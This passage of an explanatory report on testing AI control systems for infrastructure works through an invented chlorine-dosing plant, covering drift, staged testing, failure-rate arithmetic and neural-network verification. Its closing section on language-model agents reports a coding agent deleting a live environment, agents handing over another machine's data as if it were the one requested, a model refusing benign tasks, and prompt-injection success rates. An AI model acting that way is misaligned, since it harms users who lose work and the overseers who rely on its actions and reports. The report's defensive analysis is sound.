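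They describe three kinds of harder test. A stratified test scores each group of cases separately, as the coverage table does. A shifted test uses data that differ in a known way, such as readings from another make of sensor. In a contrastive test, engineers change one input and check whether the output changes as it should. The contrastive test suits the invented plant best because it needs no flood data. An engineer raises the turbidity from 2 to 42 NTU, keeps every other input the same, and finds that the second model's dose doesn't change.

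Agreement between retrained models is weaker evidence than disagreement. The tree-based model whose output stops at 3.6 mg/L would probably stop there whatever the random seed, because every copy is trained on the same records.

### Drift

Some changes happen after testing ends. *Globalization for Scalable Short-term Load Forecasting* (2025) describes sudden drift in Alberta's electricity demand from the pandemic and wildfires, slow drift as customers adopted renewable energy, and recurring drift with extreme cold. PJM had trouble with recurring drift in December 2025, and its *Cold Weather Operations* (2026) lists modelling the season's first cold spell among the challenges. Owners can also cause drift by altering a production process, which CISA warns can make a model less accurate.

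A sudden change can leave a model wrong for months. Nikseresht estimates that the pandemic cut PJM's demand by about 3.9 GW, or 4% of the average, from 9 March 2020 until demand recovered around 2 June. A model that was retrained only each January and didn't use recent demand would have forecast too high by about that much for nearly three months. The strongest of the ten other methods Nikseresht tested all used recent demand.

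Errors can also vary within an ordinary month. *System Operations Report* (Smith and Kimmel, 2026) gives PJM's average hourly error in January 2026 as 1.73%, but the largest error it lists for a single day is 7.65%. It is hard to tell one bad day from drift.

Forecast errors make this harder because they persist. If a model's forecast is too high today, it will probably be too high tomorrow, even when nothing has changed. Nikseresht shows that a standard method for detecting lasting changes, which assumes that errors are unrelated from day to day, will detect changes that never happened. It detected six in New England and six in PJM, the most it was allowed to find. A method that accounted for persistence detected four in New England and one in PJM.

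Nikseresht's detector can be set to average at least five years between false alarms, but it then takes longer to detect real shifts. To notice a shift as large as a typical day's surprise, it would need about 16 days if errors were unrelated to one another and 67 if they were as persistent as PJM's. It detects larger shifts sooner, but it did not raise the alarm about the pandemic until 5 April 2020, almost four weeks after demand fell.

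Forecast errors that persist from hour to hour also add up, so a reasonable forecast can still lead to a bad plan. Grids can cover forecast errors with pumped-storage plants, which store energy by pumping water uphill. In Nikseresht's simulations, reserves planned as if hourly errors were unrelated exceeded the plant's energy limit on 36.7% of days in New England and 57.5% in PJM. Accounting for the correlation cut this to 4.1% and 8.5%. A test of forecast accuracy would not reveal this flaw, because the forecasts could be the same in both cases.

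At the invented dosing plant, suppose that new farmland upstream adds organic matter to the river, so water of the same turbidity uses up more chlorine. Every input stays within its usual range and the coverage table looks fine, but the errors start to fall mostly in one direction. If the daily hand test is normally as likely to fall above the target as below it, nine or more low results in ten days would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors tend to carry over from one day to the next, so staff should treat a run like that as a reason to investigate. They should test the chlorine sensor first, because a sensor that has begun to read high would produce the same pattern, and retraining the model on its readings would build the sensor's error into the model.

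## How much testing and proof is enough

Good training data makes a dangerous dose less likely, but the owner of the invented plant still needs to know how likely one is before connecting the model to the pump. Tests show how a system behaves in a sample of conditions. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, but only for the equations engineers have written down. If a system must almost never fail, running it and counting failures takes far too long, so owners have to combine several kinds of evidence.

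### From recorded data to the live plant

CISA and its partners advise owners to start on equipment built for testing, where crude tests are quick to repeat, then move to more realistic systems that are still separate from production, and finally to the live plant. In practice, engineers replay recorded data through the model, run it against a simulated plant, and connect real controllers to that simulation, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. They then try shadow operation, in which the model runs on live data but nobody acts on its outputs.

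| Stage | A fault it can find at the invented plant | Something it will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The model gives too low a dose for a past storm | How the model's own doses change later readings |
| Simulation | The dose swings up and down because the model overreacts to the residual | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as pH |
| Hardware in the loop | The pump's controller reads the dose in the wrong units | Errors in the simulated chemistry |
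| Shadow operation | The sensor feed drops out every night during a backup | What the model's doses would do to the water |

Recorded data doesn't change in response to a model's outputs. Every residual in the invented plant's records followed a dose that an operator chose, and a different dose would have led to different readings. When a model's outputs affect its next inputs, small errors can build on each other. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier neural controllers that closely matched a central controller on offline data but, in a running simulation, did not reliably make the grid steadier after unfamiliar faults.

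A simulator can show how a system reacts to an AI's actions. Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, tested AI chlorine dosing on a simulated city water network. Every five minutes, the controllers set the chlorine injections at five stations, using 17 chlorine sensors and two flow readings. Occasionally, the simulator released germs or organic matter at a place the controllers could not sense directly. The researchers trained the controllers on a neural network that imitates EPANET, a standard water simulator that is too slow for training. They then scored the controllers in EPANET itself, on a three-day scenario held back from training.

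Two of the learned controllers injected almost no chlorine, less than 0.01 mg/L at each station. They still scored well on cost, even distribution and staying within the chlorine limits because the incoming water already contained chlorine. Their infection risk score was 5.16, compared with 3.63 for the controller the researchers preferred (lower is better). Infection risk was not a training target because contamination was random. An owner who looked only at the four training targets could have chosen a controller that barely disinfects the water.

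The preferred controller needs more testing too. A constant injection of 250 mg/L at every station had almost the same infection score, 3.61, although it broke the chlorine limits much more. One three-day scenario can't show which would be safer over a year. After further training, the imitation of EPANET also became smoother than EPANET itself. Monsia and colleagues welcome this because it encourages steady injections, but smoothing can also hide a brief overdose. Running the final test in the full simulator, as they did, is therefore a sensible precaution.

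Engineers can also spoil a simulated test by using it too often. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller for a simulated power grid under attack. Its developers evaluated 14 versions in 33 runs on 208 validation scenarios and used the results to decide what to keep. One change scored 16.5 points higher on a set of scenarios but raised the validation score by only 0.78, which could easily be noise. On the sealed final set, the controller completed 189 of 208 scenarios, slightly more than the 184 in validation, but its score fell from 72.93 to 64.39. The final scenarios may have been harder, or the developers may have tuned the controller to the earlier ones.

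Some evaluations use no fresh data. *Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (2026) reports testing a learned controller on the same data sequence used to train it, and lists errors in forecasts, communication and measurement among the conditions still to test. Keeping the test data away from developers avoids this problem. According to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026), NIST's new platform will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

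Many projects never leave simulation. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) attributes this, at least for reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error), to the cost and danger of experimenting on real systems. Hardware-in-the-loop testing is a compromise. In *OptiQU* (2026), a project on grid voltage control, researchers plan to connect real solar inverters, car chargers and batteries to a simulated grid through a power amplifier, and to test every algorithm on this setup before using it in the field. For a model that estimates the state of a grid, Ma and Ghamizi (2025), in *SafePowerGraph-HIL*, sent simulated readings through control-room software to a cloud database, the route real data would take.

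Testing with real equipment exposes a controller to noise and delay, but the test rig can add faults of its own. *A Modulation Strategy for Bidirectional Integrated Onboard and Wireless EV Charging* (2026) tested a conventional charger controller, with no AI, on such a rig. The cable between the simulator and the controller introduced noise that the offline simulation had not included. The way the rig's software averaged signals also produced an extra voltage step. Engineers who mistook that step for a charger fault would have tried to fix a problem the charger didn't have.

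Performance can change only slightly when real hardware replaces part of a simulation. *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance* (2025) connected real steering hardware to a simulated car for 500 attempts at controlling a skid. The success rate was 78.2%, compared with 81.8% in pure simulation. With 500 attempts, chance could account for most of that gap. The test therefore supports the narrow claim that the controller can work through real steering. The controller still failed more than a fifth of the time, and nobody had yet driven it on a wet road.

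### A learned speed-limit controller in Tennessee

Few learned controllers have gone through the whole sequence on public infrastructure. One sets the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, where electronic signs slow drivers before they reach a traffic jam. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*) trained it on a simulated seven-mile stretch and then tested it on a simulation of the full westbound route. From 1 January to 8 March 2024 it ran on live traffic data without changing any signs. It then took control of 67 sign locations, updating each every 30 seconds.

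Shadow operation let the researchers measure how quickly the controller detected jams before it controlled the signs, because a crash causes a jam whatever the signs display. Over the shadow period and the first months of live use, the controller responded in less than a minute on average, while the older rule-based system took 2.15 minutes. Shadow operation could not show how drivers would respond to the new limits.

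The most useful result for other owners is that a controller can seem more reliable than it is when it is tested with its own sensors. The researchers checked how often the controller displayed the lowest limit, 30 mph, before drivers reached slower traffic. It succeeded 98.0% of the time according to the roadside radar it used, but 88.6% of the time according to a separate system of 276 cameras. The measured share of missed warnings rose from 2.0% to 11.4%, nearly six times as many, although the controller hadn't changed. Using the model's own chlorine sensor to grade its doses at the invented plant would risk the same mistake.

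The controller still beat the older system, which gave correct warnings 74.4% of the time according to the camera data. The researchers ran the old system in shadow alongside the new one, so both were tested on the same traffic, which is much stronger evidence than comparing one June with the next.

A set of simple rules corrects the controller's output when it breaks a road requirement. According to the paper's summary, the learned policy operates without such corrections "up to 98%" of the time, but that figure excludes signs on stretches with a lower maximum speed limit. Across all signs, the policy decided 81.3% of westbound limits and 87.4% of eastbound ones. Training had treated every location alike, but six in each direction had lower maximums, so a rule had to keep correcting the policy's output there. The rules made this design flaw harmless, and a test of the model without them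 could have missed it.

The crash figures are less convincing. Zhang and colleagues report a 26% reduction in the crash rate. Crashes fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month when the signs were active (or would have been, in the year before they existed), and rose from 23.6 to 26.5 when they were inactive. The 26% appears to be the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. Total crashes hardly changed (42.0 to 42.3 a month), while traffic grew by 6.6%. The old rule-based system also ran the signs for more than eight months of the year after launch. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, but the researchers call all of these results preliminary.

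### What a clean record can prove

Suppose that a system completes n trials without failing. If its chance of failing in each trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can reject any value of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, for example, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials aren't enough to show that.

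The controller developed by Al-Refai and colleagues steadied a simulated ten-generator grid in all 24 trials, and did so 72.4% faster on average than a conventional central controller. Even with this perfect score, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 12%, so a system that failed in one fault out of nine could plausibly have had the same record. The trials covered eight kinds of fault with three delays each, and five of the eight had also appeared in training. The three new kinds account for only nine trials, which give a bound of 28%. Both bounds assume that the chosen faults were a fair sample of those on a real grid, and nobody claimed that they were.

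The invented dosing model makes 105,120 decisions a year. If the owner accepts one dangerous error in ten years, the target is one in 1,051,200 decisions. The rule requires three times as many decisions without a dangerous error, about 3.15 million, which is 30 years of records. A single dangerous error in that period would raise the requirement to about 47 years. Strictly, repairing the model would restart the count, because the old records come from a different model. If the supplier retrains the model every January, the count never gets past one year.

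A simulator could produce 3.15 million decisions in an afternoon, but they would bound the failure rate only in the simulator. If the plant set a dose every minute instead of every five minutes, it would collect 3.15 million decisions in six years, but the data would still cover only six years of storms.

Dosing decisions are also linked, because whatever causes one bad dose usually lasts long enough to cause several. Suppose that dangerous doses come in runs of 12, lasting an hour. The clean record then limits how often runs begin, not how often single doses are dangerous. To show that dangerous doses average no more than one in ten years, the plant would need a clean record 12 times as long, or 360 years. The owner could reasonably count each run as one event, and would then need only 30 years.

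Even a 30-year record may leave out the condition that matters. A flood that comes once in 50 years on average has about a 55% chance of being absent from it. The Tennessee controller made 34 million decisions in its first six months, but those months ran from March to September, so the record includes no December, January or February.

### The 1993 arguments and the replies

Two papers published in 1993 used this arithmetic to warn about software in general. In one, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aircraft software that may fail no more than once in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, and the rule above requires three times as much testing. They argued that the usual shortcuts don't work. Engineers can extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as they fix bugs, but this still takes far too much testing. They can also combine several separately written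 programs, but to show that the combination is reliable enough, they must assume that the programs fail independently, and no practical experiment could confirm that at such low failure rates.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how much a clean record can predict. They argued that, with no other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failure has about an even chance of running for the same time again. More generally, after t years without failure, the chance of s more is t/(t + s). Three clean years at the invented plant would therefore give a 50% chance of three more but only a 23% chance of ten more. Engineers need other evidence to justify greater confidence, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a careful development process or a partial proof could make up a gap of several orders of magnitude.

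Later researchers accepted the arithmetic and looked for better evidence to add to it. In 2013 Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo considered engineers who have good reason to think that a system may contain no dangerous fault. If the engineers put the chance of that at 50% before the system runs, t years without failure give at least an 83% chance of t more, even under the least favourable assumption about how often a faulty system would fail. The improvement is large, but it depends entirely on the 50%, which may be fair for a limiter with ten lines of code but is hard to defend for a neural network trained on data from three dry years.

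Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) applied the idea to pairs of systems. If a complex system works alongside one simple enough that it may have no faults, the chance that both fail on a given occasion is at most the chance that the complex one fails multiplied by the chance that the simple one contains a fault. If the invented model made one dangerous error a year, and the chance of any fault in its limiter were 1%, dangerous doses would get through at most once in 100 years on average. The 1% is hard to justify, and the limiter has to be able to stop that kind of error.

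A large fleet can also provide more evidence. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no worse than human drivers'. Waymo's fleet has now driven almost that far, though not all with the same software. A single treatment plant has no such fleet, and ten neighbouring plants with the same model would often face the same storm, so their results would not be fully independent.

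The 1993 warning is most serious for systems that must be extremely reliable. A limit of one dangerous error in ten years is about 10,000 times more lenient than the aircraft target, but testing a system against it by running it and waiting for errors would still take longer than most of the plant's equipment lasts.

### Stress tests

When engineers can create hazardous conditions safely, they don't have to wait for them to occur. A stress test puts the system into a condition from the hazard list, such as a storm or a faulty sensor, and checks whether the outcome stays acceptable. This saves a great deal of time, because most ordinary days provide no information about how the system handles these conditions.

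Suppose the invented plant's chlorine sensor starts to read too high about twice a year, or 20 times in ten years. To keep dangerous outcomes from this cause to one in ten years, the system must mishandle no more than one fault in 20, or 5%. By the zero-failure rule, 60 clean tests are enough to support that. Sixty tests with a simulated plant and real controllers might take a few weeks, and for this one hazard they could replace 30 years of waiting. The tests must cover 60 different faults, with a realistic mix of sizes, speeds and weather, because repeating one fault 60 times counts as only one test.

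The plant also has other hazards. If the owner divides the target equally among four of them, and each occurs twice a year, each needs 240 tests without a failure, and any hazard that nobody listed goes untested.

A good stress test measures how much stress the system can tolerate before it fails, which is more useful than knowing only that it passed. If the invented model is set to hold the residual at 1.0 mg/L, engineers can add an error to the sensor reading and increase it in small steps. The true residual falls below 0.2 mg/L once the error exceeds 0.8 mg/L. The maintenance team can then decide to replace any sensor that is wrong by more than, say, 0.3 mg/L.

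The overall pass rate from stress tests depends on which tests the engineers chose to run, so it is not a forecast, though people often read it as one. Suppose the invented system passes 95 of 100 storm tests and 50 of 100 sensor tests, for an overall pass rate of 72.5%. If the engineers had run 300 storm tests with the same success rate, the overall figure would have been about 84%, but the system would be no safer.

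An estimate of failures in the field has to include how often each condition occurs. The plant's records show ten storms in three years, or about 3.3 a year, and the system fails in 5% of them, or about 0.17 times a year. Two sensor faults a year, each with a 50% chance of causing a failure, add one more. The total is about 1.2 dangerous failures a year, most of them from sensor faults, so the repair money should go to the sensor. The estimate depends on accurate counts of storms and faults, and it leaves out any condition not on the list.

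Two systems with similar pass rates may not have faced the same test. In the simulated grid challenge in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, the organisers' software schedules attacks in advance, but the controller's actions affect which of them take place. A controller can therefore do better by avoiding attacks as well as by surviving them, and an owner comparing two products would want to know how much each contributed to the results.

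### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medicine offers some evidence about what happens when AI products reach the market with little testing, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its recalls. Nearly all AI devices enter the US market through 510(k) clearance, which doesn't require a trial on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices to recall records from November 2024.

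Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. The manufacturers attributed 109 of these to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by this route. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall of devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

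An owner should expect early recalls if customers are doing the testing, but the study can't establish that missing tests caused the recalls. It relied on public summaries, so a device would count as untested if the company tested it but didn't publish the results. It left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, and some devices had not been in use for long. A recall also requires someone to notice the fault, so a popular device may have more recalls than a worse one that few hospitals use. That could help explain why publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest pressure from investors as another explanation. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

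A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, 43 of which had recalls. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall than those with published studies, but the plausible range ran from 16% lower to 252% higher, so the data are compatible with no effect. The abstract's conclusion is too confident because it mentions only the higher chance of recall. Together, the two studies give some support to the idea that weak testing leads to more trouble later, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much. For a water utility, the large share of recalls in the first year is probably the more useful finding, because it is a reason to watch a new system most closely at the start.

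### Proving something about a neural network

A model that passes tests on a million inputs could still fail on the next one. Formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a range. For the invented dosing model, engineers might try to prove that no combination of readings within the operating limits produces a dose above a stated maximum, and that the dose never falls when turbidity rises and everything else stays the same.

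A tiny network is enough to show how this works. Many neural networks are built from a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and the output

ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

The quickest way to estimate how large the output can get is to calculate the range of each part separately. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the second does too, for the same reason. Adding the two upper limits gives a maximum of 2.

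That bound is safe but too high, because it treats the two parts as if both could reach 1 at once. Splitting the problem into two cases fixes this. If a is at least as large as b, the second ReLU is zero and the output is a − b, which is at most 1. If b is larger, the first ReLU is zero and the output is b − a, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the true maximum is 1. An engineer who needed to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5 could do so with the second method but not the first.

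Splitting becomes expensive quickly. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with 100 of them has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about a million trillion trillion. Modern tools therefore start with better bounds and split only where they have to. One improvement is to bound each ReLU by a straight line that still depends on the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. In the small network, the two lines add up to

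(a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1,

because a and b cancel. This gives the exact maximum without any splitting. Larger networks rarely work out so neatly, so the tools alternate between improving the bounds and splitting the cases that remain.

### What current tools can verify

An annual competition compares these tools on the same problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters (adjustable numbers) to 138 million. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because proving something about a change to one pixel of an image is much easier than proving it for every possible image.

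The scoring reflected how bad a false proof would be. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if the tool produced an input that caused it. Verification tools contain bugs like any other software, so an owner with an important property to prove could sensibly run two.

Some of the tools also report results that fall short of proof. SobolBox, which finished last, samples inputs in a well-spread pattern and can report a property as safe with what its developer calls high confidence. NNV has an option for large networks that gives only a probability. A supplier could call any of these results "verification", so the owner should ask whether the result covers every input or only most of them.

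One set of problems comes from power grids. Grid companies repeatedly calculate how much each generator should produce to meet demand cheaply without overloading anything. The full calculation is slow, so researchers train neural networks to predict the answer. The competition tools try to prove that when demand varies a little around a known case, the prediction still balances power in and out of each junction and keeps lines, generators and voltages within their limits, allowing for a set tolerance. The networks have 4,000 to 680,000 parameters and up to 402 inputs.

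This is close to a real utility problem, but it isn't yet a verified grid controller. Fewer than half of the participating teams voted to score it in the main track, so it went into a second, extended one. A tool's overall rank doesn't show how well it did on this problem. The grid researchers who set the problems acknowledge that their variations in demand do "not exactly match physical laws", so a proof could include some demands that would never occur and leave out some that would. A proof also covers only the area around selected cases.

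A prediction that stays within limits at one moment may still lead to trouble an hour later, so engineers need to prove how a controller's network and the plant behave together over time. This is harder because any looseness in the bounds grows with every step. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 competition in which four tools tackled 12 such problems. The field is active, but 12 shared problems are a small base for a technology that might one day run a city's water supply.

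### When the specification or the plant model is wrong

A proof can be correct and still not protect anyone. Suppose engineers prove that the invented model never sets a dose above 5 mg/L. In the flood described earlier, the water would use up all 5 mg/L and leave the plant with no chlorine in it. The proof would still hold, because the engineers had not specified a minimum residual. A proof also wouldn't reveal the missing pH input, because it covers only the inputs that the model has.

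Proofs about a controller also depend on equations for the system it controls. In one set of problems described by Kaulen and colleagues, tools must prove that a neural network can keep a small drone stable. The usual method is to find a quantity, similar to energy, that always decreases until the drone settles. To keep the mathematics manageable, the researchers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a second neural network that approximates them. A successful proof therefore applies to the approximation, and doesn't show that the approximation is close enough for the real drone to be stable too.

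In the equation for the invented plant, clear water at 2 NTU might use up 1.0 mg/L of chlorine, so a dose of 2.0 mg/L leaves a residual of 1.0 mg/L. If farm runoff makes the same water use up 2.0 mg/L, no chlorine is left, despite the engineers' proof. They can allow for some of this variation by proving the result for a range of chlorine use instead of a single value. If the water may use up to 0.5 mg/L more or less than the equation predicts, the residual stays between 0.5 and 1.5 mg/L, well inside the limits. The engineers still have to justify the 0.5 with measurements and check it again when the river changes.

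The network is also only one part of the system. A proof about it doesn't cover a dirty sensor, a delayed message or a pump that delivers twice the amount the controller set. Engineers have to test real equipment to find those faults, even after a successful proof.

Proof has a large practical advantage over an operating record when a supplier changes the model. The old model's 30 years of correct decisions no longer apply to the new one, but a tool can check a small network again in hours. VNN-COMP allowed at most six hours for each set of problems. The owner can therefore refuse any update that arrives without a new proof.

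## Language-model assistants and agents

A mathematical proof can cover every input to the invented dosing model because the model takes a few numbers within known ranges and gives one dose. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list its possible inputs, and "give safe advice" is hard to write as an equation. A language model can also be part of an agent, in which software gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as a database search or an email program. The model's output names a tool, and the software runs that tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. The loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

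Suppose the invented treatment plant adds an agent to help with maintenance. It reads supplier bulletins, old work orders and sensor records, and writes new work orders. It is not connected to the chlorine pump, but it could still do harm by sending a technician to take the wrong pump apart, or by deleting the records that show which pump is faulty.

### Instructions and documents in one input

A language model can mistake information for an order, unlike the plant's dosing controller, which can't treat a turbidity reading as an order to open a valve. The model receives the owner's instructions, the operator's request and every document it reads as a single stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably separates orders from information. An attacker who can get text into a document can therefore try to give the model orders, which is known as prompt injection. The same flaw can cause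 trouble without an attacker. If a bulletin about another make of pump begins "Shut down the pump and replace the seal", the maintenance agent may write a work order to do that.

In a public competition, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models this way, and every model proved vulnerable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a 0.5% rate is a risk if the attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, 200 of them at that rate would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

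Newer models resist standard attacks better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5, with no added defence, resisted the attacks in all 949 tasks where it was attacked. They caution that the result may reflect the particular attacks they used. Results did depend on the attacks in *AutoDojo* (2026), which tested a filter that screens incoming text for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model. The filter stopped all the standard attacks, but newly generated ones still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The share of ordinary tasks that the model completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

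Owners and suppliers also need common names for these attacks to use in contracts and test plans. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that focuses on agents and ways to protect them. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December, so the terms may still change.

### Permissions and the Kiro outage

In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their cloud spending went down in one region. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire, those sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

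Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

These accounts conflict less than the public argument suggests, because Amazon disputes the cause but does not deny that Kiro made the change. In the newspaper's report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the company says that Kiro requests authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the paper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers involved had not needed the usual second approval. Only unnamed sources support the 13-hour duration and the agent's decision to delete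 the environment, since Amazon's reply gives neither a duration nor a sequence of events. The paper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon says it did not affect AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company.

If Amazon's explanation is right, the outage is a good example of a design flaw, judging by the company's repairs. These included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which changes who supervises the work but not the model. The engineer's role may also have contained a bug, if someone meant to give it narrower permissions and made a mistake. But giving an agent all of its user's permissions is a design choice, and it means the agent inherits any mistake in the user's access.

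Amazon has a point that a person with the same access could have done the same damage, but people often hold permissions they would hesitate to use, and organisations rely on that hesitation more than they admit. An agent may use any tool it has, and can do so within seconds. Nobody can predict everything an agent will need, so one with few permissions will fail at some jobs. That is a better argument for broad access, but the owner can instead grant extra access for one job and withdraw it afterwards. A permission that the agent doesn't need for its normal work is excessive, even if it has never caused trouble.

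In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend that an agent never have more access than its user, and that owners restrict it further where they can. They also suggest limiting what the agent's tools can do. For example, one common command for finding files can also run programs on them, so they suggest giving the agent a version that only searches. The hypothetical maintenance agent needs to read work orders and create drafts. If its database account can also delete records, the owner should remove that permission before deployment.

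### Fluent mistakes

Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing false statements that sound plausible. A model usually writes just as smoothly when it is wrong, so the wording doesn't help readers spot the error. Amazon acknowledged in March 2026 that, in one incident affecting its online shop, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company says the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems let an engineering mistake spread too far, which may be true, but the engineer still acted on the tool's bad advice.

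Accurate data about the wrong machine can be even harder to spot. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested agents on industrial maintenance tasks from *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). In several cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The agent that had asked for the data then carried on as if it had received what it requested. At the invented plant, a request for pump 2's vibration readings might return pump 3's. The numbers would all be genuine, so a technician who checked them against the records would find no error. A few lines of ordinary code could compare the pump number and dates in the result with those in the request, and stop the job if they differed.

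*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports that failures on the same benchmark cluster around counting across documents, combining several sources and following relationships between pieces of equipment. Maintenance staff routinely ask questions that require these steps, such as how often a seal has failed since 2022. A database query can count the seal failures exactly, so the agent should run that query instead of reading the work orders and producing a number itself.

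### Small errors over many steps

Suppose that each step of a job succeeds 99% of the time and that errors are independent. The chance that 20 steps all succeed is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82%.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, nearly one in five 20-step jobs will contain an error. With 100 steps, only 37% of jobs will be free of errors. To complete 99% of 20-step jobs without an error, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time, or make one error in 2,000 steps.

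Real errors are rarely independent. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, and if it repaired half of its errors straight away, the success rate for 20 steps would rise to about 90%. But if the maintenance agent looks up the wrong pump in step 2, the next 18 steps will probably be about the wrong pump too. When errors cluster like this, fewer jobs contain errors, but those jobs are wrong almost throughout.

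Dividing the work into shorter pieces helps if each one can be checked reliably. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a piece with five steps succeeds about 95% of the time, and the agent has to repeat only those five steps when a check fails. A second language model is a weaker check than it seems because it may make the same mistake as the first, as the research on correlated errors found.

### Whether a language model should make safety decisions

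In December 2025, CISA and its partners advised that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT, mainly because of the risk that hallucinations give operators false information. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the advice is worth reconsidering.

The 2026 results are good, though well short of what a safety function needs. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, several copies of GPT-5.5 working together completed 86.6% of 97 ordinary office, banking and travel tasks. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks even though they contained no attack, perhaps because the setting resembled a security test. The paper also gives it a 69.1% success rate without added defences, which is impossible with that many refusals, so the two figures probably come from different set-ups. Such refusals would matter more in critical infrastructure, where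 refusing to shut a valve could be dangerous.

None of these tasks involved plant safety, and newer models would probably do better. But the owner also needs evidence that dangerous errors are extremely rare. GPT-5.5 had no failures in 949 attacked tasks, but that only supports an upper bound of about 0.3% on its failure rate against similar attacks. A safety function might need to be hundreds of times more reliable than that. The agencies' advice therefore still looks right, though now more because the models' reliability is unproven than because they lack ability.

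Narrower uses are easier to justify. CISA describes a predictive maintenance system that can read plant data but cannot change anything, and that logs its inputs and outputs. The uses that Sheh and Stanley list in their concept note include diagnostic assistants that give auditable reasons for their recommendations. Either would suit the invented plant, as long as staff can check the advice against another source.

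Sheh and Stanley also list agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, with tested guardrails. Such agents are harder to reconcile with the agencies' advice. An agent that disconnects an infected computer might also cut off an operator's screen or a pump's controller, so disconnecting it is a safety decision even if the product is sold as a security tool. The owner could let such an agent act on the office network but only make recommendations about OT.

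Limiting an assistant to read-only access doesn't remove every risk. If it summarises the night's alarms for the morning shift and leaves one out, it has in effect dismissed that alarm. The full list of alarms should stay on the screen beside the summary.

### Designs that separate instructions from data

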